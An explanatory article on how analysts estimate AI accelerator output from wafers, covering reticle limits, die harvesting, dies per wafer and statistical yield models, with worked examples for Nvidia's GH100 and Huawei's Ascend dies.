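# Die Yield and Die Harvesting in Estimates of AI Accelerator Production

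## How a wafer becomes accelerator dies, and where dies are lost

An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for training and running neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots. The part that does the computing is a die, a rectangular piece of silicon carrying one copy of a circuit. Factories print dozens of copies of a large circuit side by side on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 mm across, and then cut the wafer into dies. The yield is the share of dies that work. Analysts often need it to relate the number of wafers a factory can process to the number of accelerators that come out. Chipmakers seldom publish the yield of a particular chip, so analysts estimate it from the geometry of the wafer, statistical models of defects, remarks by manufacturers, the specifications of chips on sale and press reports.

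### The reticle limit

The machine that prints a die limits its size. A lithography scanner projects a pattern from a photomask, also called a reticle, onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Grunewald and Phenicie compare the mask to a custom stencil in *How AI Chips Are Made*. The scanner exposes one rectangle at a time, called the lithography field, until it has covered the wafer, and the factory repeats this layer after layer. The field of ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D*, a scanner for the "5 nm" and "3 nm" processes (trade names for recent generations of manufacturing), measures at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm². A die printed in single exposures cannot be larger than the field, and this maximum is called the reticle limit.

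In practice designers get slightly less. *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*, by Hu, Liang and colleagues at TSMC, gives the accessible field as 25.52 by 32.52 mm, about 830 mm². TSMC is the Taiwanese foundry that manufactures Nvidia's accelerators.

Nvidia's data-centre dies have been close to this size limit for years. *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024) gives their areas as 815 mm² for Volta, 826 mm² for Ampere and 814 mm² for Hopper. A larger die is more likely to contain a fatal defect, as *Yield Modeling and Analysis* (Leachman, 2014) explains, which tends to make large dies expensive. *Chiplet Actuary* (Feng and Ma, 2022) estimated that defects accounted for more than half the manufacturing cost of an 800 mm² chip on a 5 nm process. That estimate dates from when the process was younger, but defects still make larger dies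 more expensive. Tirumala and Wong favour large dies because circuits on the same die can exchange more data per unit of area, with less delay and less energy, than circuits on separate dies. With no room left to enlarge the die, Nvidia put two in one package for Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, for a total of more than 1,600 mm². According to Nvidia, a link carrying 10 terabytes per second joins the two dies into a single processor.

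ASML's High NA machines, the newest scanners, print finer detail but do not allow larger dies. *ASML throws weight behind bigger EUV masks* (van Gerven, 2024) reports that their field is only 26 by 16.5 mm, or 429 mm², about half the size of a Hopper die. A larger photomask would restore the full field. In September, ASML and TSMC (2026) announced an initiative to introduce one, with a pilot line planned by 2031 and readiness for production by 2033.

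### From blank wafer to finished accelerator

A wafer spends weeks in the fabrication plant, or fab. Machines deposit thin films, print patterns on them, etch parts away and repeat the cycle. Intel's *How Silicon Die Become Chip Packages* puts the number of processing steps in the thousands. The fab can lose entire wafers to rough handling, a skipped or repeated step, or a tool running the wrong recipe. Leachman calls the share of wafers that survive "line yield"; the lost wafers are wafer scrap.

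Wafer scrap rarely makes the news, but it did after a magnitude 6.4 earthquake struck Taiwan on 21 January 2025. TSMC had to discard wafers in process and estimated its losses at about NT$5.3 billion after insurance (TSMC, 2025). Tom's Hardware relayed a report that the earthquake may have affected 20,000 wafers (*Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers*). Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its dataset on chip components gives a median estimate of about 686,000 wafers for TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm output that quarter. Even if all 20,000 wafers had come from those processes and been scrapped, the loss would have been about 3% of that output.

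Wafers that survive go to wafer test, also called wafer sort or probe. In *Known Good Die*, McLellan (2019) describes how a probe card, usually made for one design and carrying up to a couple of thousand fine contacts, is lowered onto a die, and a tester runs a program through it. A database records which dies passed. The large losses show up at this stage. Particles, scratches, pinholes and stray metal cause many of them, but others are unrelated to scattered defects. Near the rim of the wafer, for instance, the thickness of the deposited films is harder to control, and Leachman notes that whole groups of dies there can fail.

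A die with a fault can still be sold. Accelerators contain many copies of the same core, so the manufacturer can permanently disable a bad one, typically by setting tiny fuses on the die, and sell what remains. Disabling a core is called fusing off, and selling a partly faulty die in this way is called harvesting. Jeulin (2024) gives a simple example from ordinary processors, in which an eight-core chip with one or two weak cores is sold as a six-core model. Harvesting can raise the yield considerably. Manufacturers can also fuse off cores that work well, so a disabled core does not prove that there was a defect.

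Next comes dicing. A saw separates the dies, and the factory throws away those that failed. (Grunewald and Phenicie place the cutting before the test. McLellan has the test first, as does eWeek's *Inside Intel's Chip Creation and Innovation*; the order makes no difference to the arithmetic.)

The good dies then go into packages. Most high-end accelerators use TSMC's Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS) packaging. In the usual sequence, as Hu and colleagues describe it, TSMC first makes an interposer, a layer of dense wiring, in wafer form. It places compute dies on the interposer next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that supplies them with data, and bonds the dies and stacks to the interposer through microscopic bumps. Then it cuts the interposer wafer into modules and mounts each module on a substrate, the base that connects it to a circuit board. Packages can fail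 at any of these joints.

Final test and burn-in follow. Burn-in runs parts at raised voltage and temperature to expose those that would fail early. Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Accelerator Testing Depends On DFT Innovations* describes a further step, system-level test, in which the package runs realistic software alongside other hardware. Some faults appear only in this test, including rare errors that silently corrupt data. Epoch AI allows one to four weeks for wafer test and dicing and about eight more for packaging, assembly and final testing, so many of the wafers completed in one quarter become accelerators in the next.

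### The production identity

All of this reduces to one line of arithmetic:

working accelerators = wafers × gross dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per package

The values in the table are invented, and chosen to give round numbers.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | Finished wafers that leave the fab | 10 |
| Gross dies per wafer | Complete dies that fit on a wafer, working or not | 60 |
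| Die yield | Share of gross dies that pass the test for at least one product that will be sold | 80% |
| Packaging yield | Share of packages that still work after tested dies and memory have been joined | 95% |
| Dies per package | Compute dies in one accelerator | 2 |

Ten wafers carry 600 gross dies, a count set by the geometry of the die and wafer. Of these, 480 pass. They fill 240 packages, of which 228 work.

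Epoch AI uses the same identity in reverse, dividing the number of accelerators by dies per wafer, die yield and packaging yield to estimate how many wafers a designer used. Its "dies per wafer" already accounts for the number of dies in each accelerator, so the formula has no separate term for that. Anyone who uses its figures to calculate Blackwell production and divides by two again for the chip's two dies will get half the correct answer.

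Epoch AI's estimate has no term for scrapped wafers because it derives wafer supply from TSMC's revenue on shipped wafers, which excludes scrap. An estimate based on a fab's capacity, or on the number of wafers it starts, must also be multiplied by the line yield.

Epoch AI puts typical die yields on advanced processes at 50 to 85%, falling as dies get larger, but puts packaging yield at 95 to 99% for CoWoS-S, the version with a single silicon interposer. The newer CoWoS-L, which Nvidia adopted for Blackwell, replaces that interposer with small silicon bridges set in moulding compound, because an interposer three times the size of a lithography field has yield problems of its own. Early CoWoS-L yields were lower. Epoch AI reports that a mask change fixed the problem by late 2024, though it still assumes a somewhat lower yield for CoWoS-L than for CoWoS-S.

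### Why two dies do not square the yield

A Blackwell accelerator needs two good dies. Wafer test removes the bad dies before pairing, so the number of pairs is the number of good dies divided by two. In the example, 80% of the 600 dies are good, which makes 240 pairs and, after packaging losses, 228 accelerators. Squaring the die yield to get 64% would be correct only if TSMC paired dies without testing them first. That method gives 192 good pairs and about 182 accelerators. It lowers the estimate by a fifth at 80% die yield and by half at 50%.

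Whether to test dies before packaging them depends on cost. McLellan points out that a manufacturer with high yields might skip wafer test for a cheap single-die chip and discard the occasional bad package, since the die inside was worthless anyway. In a package with several dies, however, one bad die also wastes the good ones. The industry therefore insists on "known good dies", which are tested as thoroughly as possible before assembly.

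The term "known good" is a little optimistic, however. In *Challenges and Opportunities in 3DIC Test*, Tadayon, then head of assembly and test research at Intel, acknowledged that package tests still catch a significant number of defects. A die runs hotter in the package than on the wafer, is slightly warped instead of flat, and has all of its connections instead of only some. His paper is about stacked chips, which are harder to test than side-by-side dies, but these differences apply to both.

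The squaring argument does hold for these escapes. If 2% of the dies that pass wafer test are bad, about 96% of two-die packages contain two good dies. If joining succeeds 99% of the time, the packaging yield is about 95%. Most of that loss comes from faults in the silicon, but it is counted in the packaging term because the faults were found only after assembly. The identity still gives the right total as long as the analyst counts the loss once.

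### What a failed package takes with it

In the ten-wafer example, 12 packages fail, and they contain 24 dies that had passed wafer test. If 2% of the 480 passing dies were faulty, as assumed above, about 10 of the 24 were faulty and about 14 were good. If each package holds eight stacks of HBM, as Blackwell's does, 96 stacks are also lost. Epoch AI treats the dies and memory in a failed CoWoS package as scrap, which raises its estimates of the wafers and memory used per working accelerator.

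Manufacturers limit die losses by choosing the order of assembly. Feng and Ma compare two options. In chip-first assembly, the manufacturer builds the wiring layer around dies that are already in place, so any flaw in the wiring destroys them. In chip-last assembly, the manufacturer completes the wiring layer first and can reject a bad one before attaching any dies. CoWoS-L is a chip-last process. A 2022 article in Chip Scale Review lists protecting costly HBM among the advantages of a similar process.

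Chip-last assembly cannot remove the risk in the bonding itself, which grows with the number of parts. In Feng and Ma's model, the chance that a package survives is *y*₂ⁿ × *y*₃, where *y*₂ is the yield of bonding one chip to the interposer, *n* is the number of chips and *y*₃ is the yield of bonding the interposer to the substrate. If a package has two compute dies and eight memory stacks, and every bond succeeds 99% of the time, about 90% of packages survive. To reach 95%, each bond has to succeed about 99.5% of the time. Adding a second compute die therefore lowers packaging yield, though by far less than squaring the die yield would suggest.

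### Three meanings of "yield"

Published definitions of yield differ. Grunewald and Phenicie define it as the percentage of chips that are free of defects. Epoch AI defines logic die yield as the fraction of dies on a wafer that pass testing. Samsung's *Eight Major Steps to Semiconductor Fabrication, Part 8* (2015) describes yield as the percentage of chips on a wafer that are functional, but does not specify whether a die with two cores disabled counts as functional. A news report may give no definition, and its yield figure may refer to finished packages.

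If 300 of the 600 dies on the ten wafers have no fatal defect, and another 180 can be sold once the manufacturer disables their faulty parts, the perfect-die yield is 50%. The die yield, which counts every sellable die, is 80%. The packaging yield is 95%. A headline writer could truthfully call any of these three figures "the yield" of this accelerator.

Only the 80% belongs in the die-yield term. An analyst who reads the 50% as die yield gets about 143 accelerators instead of 228, more than a third too few. Reading the 95% as die yield gives about 271, nearly a fifth too many. A fourth figure in use is the share of gross dies that end up in a working accelerator, which here is 76%. It already includes packaging losses, so multiplying it by the packaging yield would deduct them twice.

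## How many large dies fit on a wafer

The number of gross dies on a wafer is the number of whole rectangular dies that fit within the circle. Dies as large as Nvidia's leave about a quarter of the wafer's area unused, even before any losses to defects.

### The usual approximation

A common shortcut appears both in *SIAM* (2021), a paper on accelerators built from several small dies, and in AnySilicon's *Die Per Wafer (free) Calculator*:

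gross dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

Here *d* is the wafer's diameter and *S* is the die's area. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, as if there were no waste. The second term subtracts the dies lost at the edge. It divides the wafer's circumference, πd, by the diagonal of a square die, √(2S), so the formula deducts one die for each diagonal's length of edge.

A contributor to a mathematics forum, writing as Nominal Animal, gives a derivation in *how many squares can go in circle?* (2019). Take a square die with sides of length *L* and a wafer of radius *r*. If the centre of the die is at least half a diagonal (L/√2) from the rim, the whole die fits in any orientation. The centres of these dies lie in a circle of radius r − L/√2, and each die occupies an area of L², so their number is about

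π(r − L/√2)²/L² = πr²/L² − √2πr/L + π/2

Dropping the last term, which is about 1.6 dies, gives the usual formula. Nominal Animal calls that term insignificant, which is true for a small chip with hundreds of copies on a wafer, but for a die near the reticle limit the term is 2 or 3% of the count.

The same answer calls the formula "quite conservative", and the geometry supports this. A die needs half a diagonal of clearance only where one of its corners points at the rim, and can sit closer where a flat side faces it. The formula also ignores that the manufacturer can shift the whole pattern to fit the most dies.

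Epoch AI assumes that the outer 3 mm of a 300 mm wafer is unusable, which makes *d* 294 mm. GH100, the Hopper die in Nvidia's H100 accelerator, has an area of 814 mm². The first term is then 83.4 and the second is 22.9, so the formula gives about 60 dies.

### Counting die by die

Software can count the dies exactly. According to Ferris-Prabhu's *An algebraic expression to count the number of chips on a wafer* (1989), most such programs lay a grid of dies over the wafer and measure the distance from the wafer's centre to the farthest corner of each die. They count a die if that distance is less than the usable radius.

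The grid is usually regular because a saw normally cuts right across the wafer, which requires the dies to line up in both directions (Graening, Talukdar and colleagues, 2025, *CATCH*). A regular grid allows only a limited set of placement schemes (Ng, Tam and colleagues, 2020, *A Review of Wafer Packing and New Results*), so a program can try each one and keep the best.

Suppose GH100 measures 26 by 31.3 mm and the saw lanes between dies are 0.1 mm wide. If one die is centred on the wafer, 67 dies fit, in rows of 3, 7, 9, 9, 11, 9, 9, 7 and 3. If the wafer's centre falls where four dies meet, 64 fit. If it falls on the middle of a die's long side, 62 fit.

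The formula's 60 is therefore about a tenth below the best grid. It is a cautious estimate, and a fab can beat it.

### Three accelerator dies

The table adds two dies designed by Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips. The Ascend 910C contains two of the dies that the Ascend 910B uses one of, and Epoch AI estimates their area at about 665 mm² each. It estimates the compute dies in the newer Ascend 950 at about 400 mm² each. The last column gives the best centred grid for three plausible shapes of each die, again with 0.1 mm lanes and a 3 mm rim.

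| Die | Area | Whole wafer area ÷ die area | Formula | Best grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GH100 | 814 mm² | 86 | about 60 | 64–67 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | about 665 mm² | 106 | about 77 | 82–85 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 compute die | about 400 mm² | 176 | about 137 | 142–148 |

Morgan Stanley's reported count for the 910B die is 78 per wafer, one more than the formula gives with a 3 mm rim. With a 2 mm rim, the formula gives 78. The bank's count is weak confirmation of the formula, because the bank may have used the same one.

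The formula underestimates the count for all three dies by roughly 4 to 10%. Refined versions shrink the edge term, and some replace √S with the average of the die's width and height. That substitution hardly matters for GH100, where √S is 28.5 mm and the average is 28.7 mm. Shrinking the edge term matters more. Cutting it by a fifth gives 65, 82 and 144 dies, all within the ranges in the last column.

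Ng and colleagues' own simple approximation is generally within 5% of the best count. In most cases the error is below 1% when the long side of the die is less than 1% of the wafer's usable radius. GH100's long side is about 21% of the radius, so one row more or less at the rim noticeably changes the count.

Smaller dies also waste less of the wafer because they fill its curved edge better. The formula gives 78% more Ascend 950 dies than 910B dies per wafer, compared with 66% more going by area alone. Huawei gets this gain even without any improvement in yield.

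### The error of dividing area by area

Leaving out the edge term makes the die count too high. Dividing the area of a 300 mm wafer, about 70,700 mm², by the area of GH100 gives 86 dies, which is some 40% more than the formula's count and 28% more than the best grid's. Introductory texts use this simple division. *IMD1 Integrated Circuit Cost*, a textbook supplement, uses it but acknowledges that it ignores the area near the border where no die fits.

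Deducting a flat percentage still overcounts large dies. AnySilicon suggests subtracting about 10% in a spreadsheet, which is about what the formula gives for a die 10 mm square. But the share lost at the edge grows in proportion to the side of the die, and for GH100 the formula gives 27%. Taking 10% off 86 leaves 77 GH100 dies, at least ten too many.

Copying the formula from AnySilicon's page can cause another error. The page defines die size as an area in square millimetres, but in the typed-out formula the square root covers only the 2 and not the die size. Entered that way, the formula gives an edge correction of less than one die for GH100, and the result is again about 86.

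### What moves the count by a few dies

Two analysts who agree on the area of a die can still get different counts, because the count also depends on the die's width and height, the width of the lanes between dies, the width of the wafer's unusable rim and the number of sites reserved for testing. The die calculator from TechInsights, a firm that analyses chips by taking them apart, takes all of these as inputs.

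Die shape has a modest effect on how many accelerators fit on a wafer, because the lithography field leaves little choice of shape. The field is only 26 mm wide, so no die above 676 mm² can be square. *Nvidia chip cost calculation*, a post that tries to price Blackwell, assumes a die 28 mm square, which would not fit. GH100 must be between 26 by 31.3 mm and 24.7 by 33 mm. The first shape gives 67 dies per wafer, the second gives 65, and one in between gives 64.

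Scribe lines, the lanes between dies, affect the count much less for large dies than for small ones. AnySilicon warns that ignoring them can inflate the count by 5 to 10%, which is true of dies 2 to 4 mm across with lanes 0.1 mm wide. For GH100, the same lanes add about 0.7% to the area each die occupies and lower the formula's count by half a die.

The unusable rim, or edge exclusion, can have a larger effect. Ferris-Prabhu gave its usual width as 1 to 2 mm in 1989, and Epoch AI now assumes 3 mm. In the formula, each extra millimetre lowers the count by about one GH100 die, but on a real grid the count can fall by several dies at once. Widening the rim from 3 to 4 mm cuts off the outer dies in the top and bottom rows of the 67-die layout, and the best layout then holds 64.

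Some manufacturers don't have to place dies on a regular grid. Graening and colleagues note that methods such as plasma dicing, which etches the lanes between dies instead of sawing them, allow more flexible placement. If each row can shift sideways independently, up to 71 GH100 dies fit on a wafer.

Fabs put test structures in the scribe lines where they can, but often have to give up some die sites as well, according to Semiconductor Digest. Losing one site reduces a GH100 wafer's output by about 1.5%, but has little effect on a wafer with thousands of small chips.

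Outsiders rarely know these details. AnySilicon recommends getting the final count from the foundry, because lane widths, rims and test structures differ between foundries and processes. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says its dies-per-wafer figures come from public specifications and analyst reports, and its model uses low, middle and high values to allow for the uncertainty.

### How well analysts know the die area

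The areas of Nvidia's dies are well established. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GH100* lists 814 mm², which matches the figure TechPowerUp had earlier reported from an Nvidia white paper. Yole Group's *Technology, Process and Cost*, a teardown study of the H100, notes that its die is smaller than the die of its predecessor, the A100, which fits the published areas.

Die areas reported before the manufacturer publishes them can be far off. In January 2022 a leaker put GH100 at slightly less than 1,000 mm², and Wccftech repeated the claim in *NVIDIA GH100 Hopper flagship GPU to measure about 1000mm2*. An analyst using that figure would have estimated about 47 dies per wafer, more than a fifth too few. Club386 correctly doubted the claim in *Nvidia next gen Hopper GPU to be largest most powerful ever* because a die that large would exceed the reticle limit.

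The areas of Huawei's dies are approximate, so the die counts are too. For dies of this size, an error of 1% in the area changes the count by a little over 1% in the opposite direction. The formula gives 137 dies for the Ascend 950 compute die, but it would give 145 if the die's area were 380 mm² and 130 if it were 420 mm².

### A hard limit

Although the gross die count is uncertain by a few dies, it is the one hard physical limit in the production identity. A fab can add wafers and raise its yield, but it cannot get more working dies from a wafer than the wafer has complete dies. The yield ceiling depends on this limit because it is the upper bound on output if every gross die works.

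The ceiling on good dies per wafer should use the die count from the best layout, because the formula's count is too low. A fab that fits 67 GH100 dies on a wafer and gets 95% of them to work has about 64 good dies, more than the formula's 60. The limit is about 67 for a sawn GH100 wafer, or 71 to allow for staggered rows.

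## The statistical models that turn defect density into yield

A wafer with room for 67 GH100 dies rarely produces 67 working ones. The number that work depends largely on the defect density, D0, which is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre of wafer. Several formulas use D0 and the die area, A, to calculate the perfect-die yield, which excludes harvested dies. They differ in how they model the spread of defects over wafers. The choice of formula hardly matters for a small chip, but for GH100 it can change the calculated yield by more than ten percentage points.

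### Defects that fall independently

The simplest assumption is that each defect lands at random, wherever the others fell. Divide a die into n tiny patches of equal area. The die contains AD0 defects on average, so each patch has a probability of AD0/n of containing one. The die is perfect only if every patch escapes, which has the probability

(1 − AD0/n)ⁿ

As n grows, this approaches

Y = e^(−AD0)

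where e is about 2.718. This is the Poisson model, which takes its name from the distribution that describes counts of rare, independent events.

At a D0 of 0.1 per cm², a GH100 die, which measures 8.14 cm², has 0.814 defects on average, and the formula gives a yield of 44%. On a wafer with 67 dies, about 55 defects land on dies, but they spoil only 37 dies because some have more than one defect. About 30 dies have no defects, 24 have one and 13 have two or more.

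The Poisson model is convenient because yields multiply. Leachman points out that if D0 is the sum of contributions from separate manufacturing steps, the overall yield is the product of the yields of the steps, so an engineer can easily work out how much reducing defects in one step would raise the overall yield. By the same rule, doubling the area of a die squares its yield.

Early measurements showed yield falling roughly exponentially as chips got larger, according to Boning's MIT lecture course *Control of Manufacturing Processes* (2008). But in 1964 B. T. Murphy of Bell Labs found that the exponential formula underestimated the yield of large chips, according to *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* by Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Dshkhunyan.

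### Defect density that varies

Murphy's remedy was to treat defect density as a variable instead of a single number. Leachman notes that it varies widely between chips, between wafers and between lots, which are batches of wafers that a fab processes together.

Suppose half of the wafers have 0.05 defects per cm² and the other half have 0.15, so the average is still 0.1. The Poisson formula gives GH100 a yield of 67% on the cleaner wafers and 29% on the dirtier ones, which averages to 48%, compared with 44% if every wafer had the average density. Variation around the same average always raises the yield because the curve of e^(−AD) flattens as D increases. A wafer below the average density therefore gains more good dies than a wafer equally far above it loses.

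To include every possible density, Murphy averaged the Poisson yield over a probability distribution f(D):

Y = ∫ e^(−AD) f(D) dD

The answer depends on the shape of f(D). Murphy chose a triangle running from zero to 2D0, with its peak at D0. A short way to do the integral starts from two independent numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and D0. Their sum has exactly this triangular distribution, for the same reason that seven is the commonest total of two dice. For one such number U, the average of e^(−AU) is (1 − e^(−AD0))/AD0. The numbers are independent, so the two averages multiply, and the result is Murphy's formula:

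Y = ((1 − e^(−AD0))/AD0)²

R. B. Seeds proposed an exponential distribution instead, f(D) = e^(−D/D0)/D0, in which the lowest densities are the most common. The integral becomes

Y = (1/D0) ∫ e^(−D(A + 1/D0)) dD = 1/(1 + AD0)

Boning explains this shape by arguing that high defect densities should be rare, because a factory that kept producing very dirty wafers would fix its process. A student objected that the last few defects are the hardest to remove, so the curve should flatten near zero. Boning replied that few factories could collect enough wafers to settle the exact shape, and that getting the trend roughly right was enough. But a rough trend isn't quite enough for a die as large as GH100, because at 0.1 defects per cm², Murphy's triangle gives a yield of 47% and Seeds's exponential gives 55%.

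### The negative binomial model

A more flexible choice for f(D) is the gamma distribution, which has a second parameter, α, to set its shape:

f(D) = (α/D0)^α D^(α−1) e^(−αD/D0) / Γ(α)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions and makes the total probability equal to one. Multiplying f(D) by e^(−AD) only changes the rate in the exponent from α/D0 to A + α/D0. Because the integral of D^(α−1) e^(−rD) is Γ(α)/r^α for any rate r, the yield is

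Y = ((α/D0)/(A + α/D0))^α = (1 + AD0/α)^(−α)

In the negative binomial model, the standard deviation of the defect density is D0/√α, so the density varies more when α is low. The standard deviation is 71% of the average at α = 2 and 45% at α = 5.

Setting α to 1 gives the Seeds formula. As α grows without limit, the variation disappears and the formula approaches the Poisson model. (As α approaches zero, the formula gives a yield of 100%, although Boning's lecture places Seeds at that limit.) No value of α gives Murphy's formula exactly, but Leachman notes that α = 5 comes close. For GH100 at 0.1 defects per cm², α = 5 gives a yield of 47.0% and Murphy's formula gives 46.8%.

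Engineers call α the clustering parameter because defects bunch together when their density varies from place to place. UMBC's *Economics*, a university lecture on chip testing, illustrates the effect with two wafers of 22 chips each. The wafer with scattered defects has 12 good chips and the wafer with clustered defects has 17, because several defects in a cluster can hit the same chip.

Bogdanov and colleagues derive a similar distribution from an urn of black and white balls, which stand for faulty and good components. After each random draw, the ball goes back into the urn with another of the same colour. Drawing a black ball therefore makes the next draw more likely to be black, just as one fault makes another more likely in the model. When faults are rare among a very large number of components, their count follows the negative binomial distribution.

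A manufacturer can estimate α by counting defects on many dies. If the counts have mean μ and variance σ², then

α = μ²/(σ² − μ)

If defects were independent, the variance would equal the mean, so the denominator measures the extra variance that clustering causes. Outsiders don't have these counts. Leachman acknowledges this as a drawback of the model, because you can't determine α from die yield and die area alone.

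### How much the choice matters for GH100

The table applies the four formulas to GH100 and to a die of 100 mm², a typical size for a phone processor.

| Die | D0 per cm² | Poisson | Murphy | Negative binomial, α = 2 | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GH100, 814 mm² | 0.05 | 67% | 67% | 69% | 71% |
| GH100, 814 mm² | 0.1 | 44% | 47% | 51% | 55% |
| GH100, 814 mm² | 0.2 | 20% | 24% | 30% | 38% |
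| Phone die, 100 mm² | 0.05 | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Phone die, 100 mm² | 0.1 | 90.5% | 90.6% | 90.7% | 90.9% |
| Phone die, 100 mm² | 0.2 | 81.9% | 82.1% | 82.6% | 83.3% |

At 0.1 defects per cm², the Seeds model gives a yield 11 percentage points higher than the Poisson model for GH100, but less than half a point higher for the phone die. On a wafer with 67 GH100 dies, Poisson gives 30 perfect dies and Seeds gives 37. At 0.2 defects per cm², Seeds gives almost twice as many as Poisson.

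The gap is small for small dies because every formula is close to 1 − AD0 when AD0 is small. The formulas first differ in the next term of the series, which is (1 + 1/α)(AD0)²/2 for the negative binomial. That term grows with the square of the area, so it is 66 times as large for GH100 as for the phone die, although later terms cancel part of the difference.

Leachman's rule of thumb that the Poisson model is accurate when a die averages fewer than one defect is too loose for dies as large as GH100. At 0.1 defects per cm², a GH100 die averages 0.814 defects, which meets the condition, yet the models' yield estimates differ by 11 percentage points.

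The value of α is also uncertain. Bogdanov and colleagues give its typical range as roughly 0.3 to 7. Across that range, GH100's yield would fall from 67% to 46% at the same defect density. They also write that clustering effectively disappears once α exceeds 4 or 5, so the Poisson formula is adequate. That holds for small chips, but for GH100 at 0.2 defects per cm², α = 5 gives a yield of 24% and Poisson gives 20%.

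Even so, an error in D0 usually matters more than the choice of formula. With α fixed at 2, raising the density from 0.05 to 0.2 cuts GH100's yield from 69% to 30%.

### Dies larger than a cluster

Bogdanov and colleagues explain that the usual negative binomial formula assumes each cluster of defects is larger than a chip, with the defects spread evenly inside it. This assumption may fail for the largest dies. For chips of about a square inch, which may be larger than a cluster, they describe a "medium-area" version that divides the wafer into blocks that vary independently of one another and applies the negative binomial to each block.

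GH100 measures 1.26 square inches. If it spanned two independent blocks, each with an α of 2, its yield at 0.1 defects per cm² would be 48% instead of 51%. With four blocks it would be 46%. A die that covers several blocks averages out their good and bad patches, which lowers its yield towards the Poisson figure. An α that fits small chips may therefore overestimate an accelerator's yield.

Variation between whole wafers has the opposite effect, because it affects every block on a wafer together. In *Multilevel Clustering Fault Model for IC Manufacture*, Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Rudnev add such layers of variation one at a time. For an imaginary chip with about 16 million components, they calculate yields of 19% with no clustering, 64% with one level and 79% with two. The gaps are wide partly because their parameters correspond to an α of 0.2 at the first level, which is below the range they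 give as typical.

### Bose-Einstein and defects per layer

Another formula, the Bose-Einstein model, counts defects layer by layer. The idea is that most fatal defects arise in a few difficult layers, such as those for the metal wiring. If each of n critical layers has a Seeds yield, and the die needs all of them to be good, then

Y = (1/(1 + AD))ⁿ

The D in this formula is the defect density of one layer. *Yield Models*, a set of lecture slides, warns that it is not the same value as in the Poisson and binomial models. With ten critical layers and 0.01 defects per cm² in each, the formula gives GH100 a yield of 46%. Mistaking the 0.01 for a total and putting it into the Poisson formula would give 92%, while entering the total of 0.1 as the density of each layer would give 0.3%.

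If the density of each layer is the total divided by the number of layers, n, the Bose-Einstein formula becomes (1 + AD0/n)^(−n), which is the negative binomial with n in place of α. Feng and Ma use the total density, so they can write one formula and describe its exponent as either a clustering parameter or a number of critical levels. This equivalence may also explain why *Modeling the yield of mixed-technology die* (1998), by Horton of the chipmaker Cypress Semiconductor, recommends a higher α for complex processes with more masks.

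### Critical area

So far A has been the area of the whole die, but a particle causes a fault only if it lands in certain places. The critical area is the part of the die where a particle of a given size would cause a fault. Boning gives the example of two metal wires with a gap between them. A conducting particle much larger than the gap will short the wires almost wherever it lands, while one much smaller than the gap will almost never join them. Calculating the critical area of a whole chip requires the layout of every layer and the distribution of particle sizes.

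Two dies of equal size can therefore have different yields on the same production line. Stapper and Rosner (1995), in *Integrated circuit yield management and yield analysis*, argued that yield depends on the design and layout and is not necessarily a function of chip area. In *Design-Manufacturing Interface*, Maly, Heineken and colleagues plotted eight products from a single line and found that yield rose with die area, a trend that none of the formulas above can produce. To explain this, they used a model that treats defects as disks of extra or missing material and determines which circuits each disk would break.

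Analysts outside the industry cannot see the layout of an accelerator, so they use the full die area and a D0 that counts only the particles that do damage. If 0.2 particles land on each square centimetre and half of them fall where they do damage, D0 is 0.1 per square centimetre. That figure will suit another chip only if its circuits are about as densely packed and as sensitive to particles. A die with a lot of empty space, or with wires set wider apart than the process minimum, should have a higher yield than that D0 predicts.

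### Losses that do not come from scattered defects

A layer printed slightly out of line can ruin dies in a repeating pattern, and so can the uneven films near the rim. Engineers usually represent systematic yield loss with a separate factor:

Y = Ys × Yr

Yr comes from one of the defect formulas, and Ys is the share of dies unaffected by systematic problems. Horton had noticed the need for such a factor in factory data. Every defect formula gives a yield of 100% as the die area approaches zero, but the actual yields of tiny dies levelled off at 95 to 97%. He suggested multiplying all yields by about 0.96.

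Whether a loss is counted in Ys or in D0 makes a large difference to the estimated yield of big dies. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) was the chip industry's shared forecast of its technical needs. ITRS's *Yield Enhancement* (2003) assumed an overall yield of 75% for a 140 mm² microprocessor in volume production, the product of a systematic factor of 90% and a random yield of 83%. With α = 2, the random yield corresponds to 0.14 faults per cm². The roadmap also gave a figure of 0.22 faults per cm², which includes all losses and reproduces the 75% without a separate systematic factor.

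For the 140 mm² die the two versions are interchangeable. For a die the size of GH100, the first gives 37% and the second gives 28%, because putting systematic losses into D0 makes them grow with area. (These are planning assumptions from 2003 and do not describe Nvidia's process.)

Leachman describes a way to separate the two kinds of loss using a map of good and bad dies on a wafer. The engineer groups neighbouring dies into pairs, treats each pair as one large die that works only if both dies work, and repeats this with groups of three, four and more. This gives yields for a range of areas from a single product. Under the Poisson model, the logarithm of yield plotted against area is a straight line whose slope is −D0 and whose intercept is the logarithm of Ys.

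The method sorts losses by whether they grow with die area, which only roughly separates them by cause. Leachman notes that losses near the rim are heavier for large dies, so the method counts some of them in D0. Rim losses could matter a good deal for GH100, because 24 of the dies in the 67-die layout lie along the outer edge of the grid.

A second method in Leachman's notes assumes that the best-yielding position on the wafer has no systematic losses. In data from 755 wafers, the average yield was 43.1% and the best position yielded 57%. After allowing for luck at that position, Leachman estimated a random yield of 51.8%, which implies a systematic factor of 83.2%.

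### Tests against factory data

The case for the gamma distribution began with measurements at IBM. *Defect density distribution for LSI yield calculations* (Stapper, 1973) reported that the measured defect densities appeared to follow gamma distributions. *Integrated circuit yield statistics* (Stapper, Armstrong and Saji, 1983) derived a general theory from the way defects and faults form during manufacture. The theory included many of the earlier models and gave IBM's engineers a practical tool for controlling production.

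Bogdanov and colleagues cite five works for their view that the gamma distribution is probably the most accurate choice. One is J. A. Cunningham's 1990 evaluation of yield models. Stapper is an author of three of the other four, so the five works provide less independent support than five works by different authors would.

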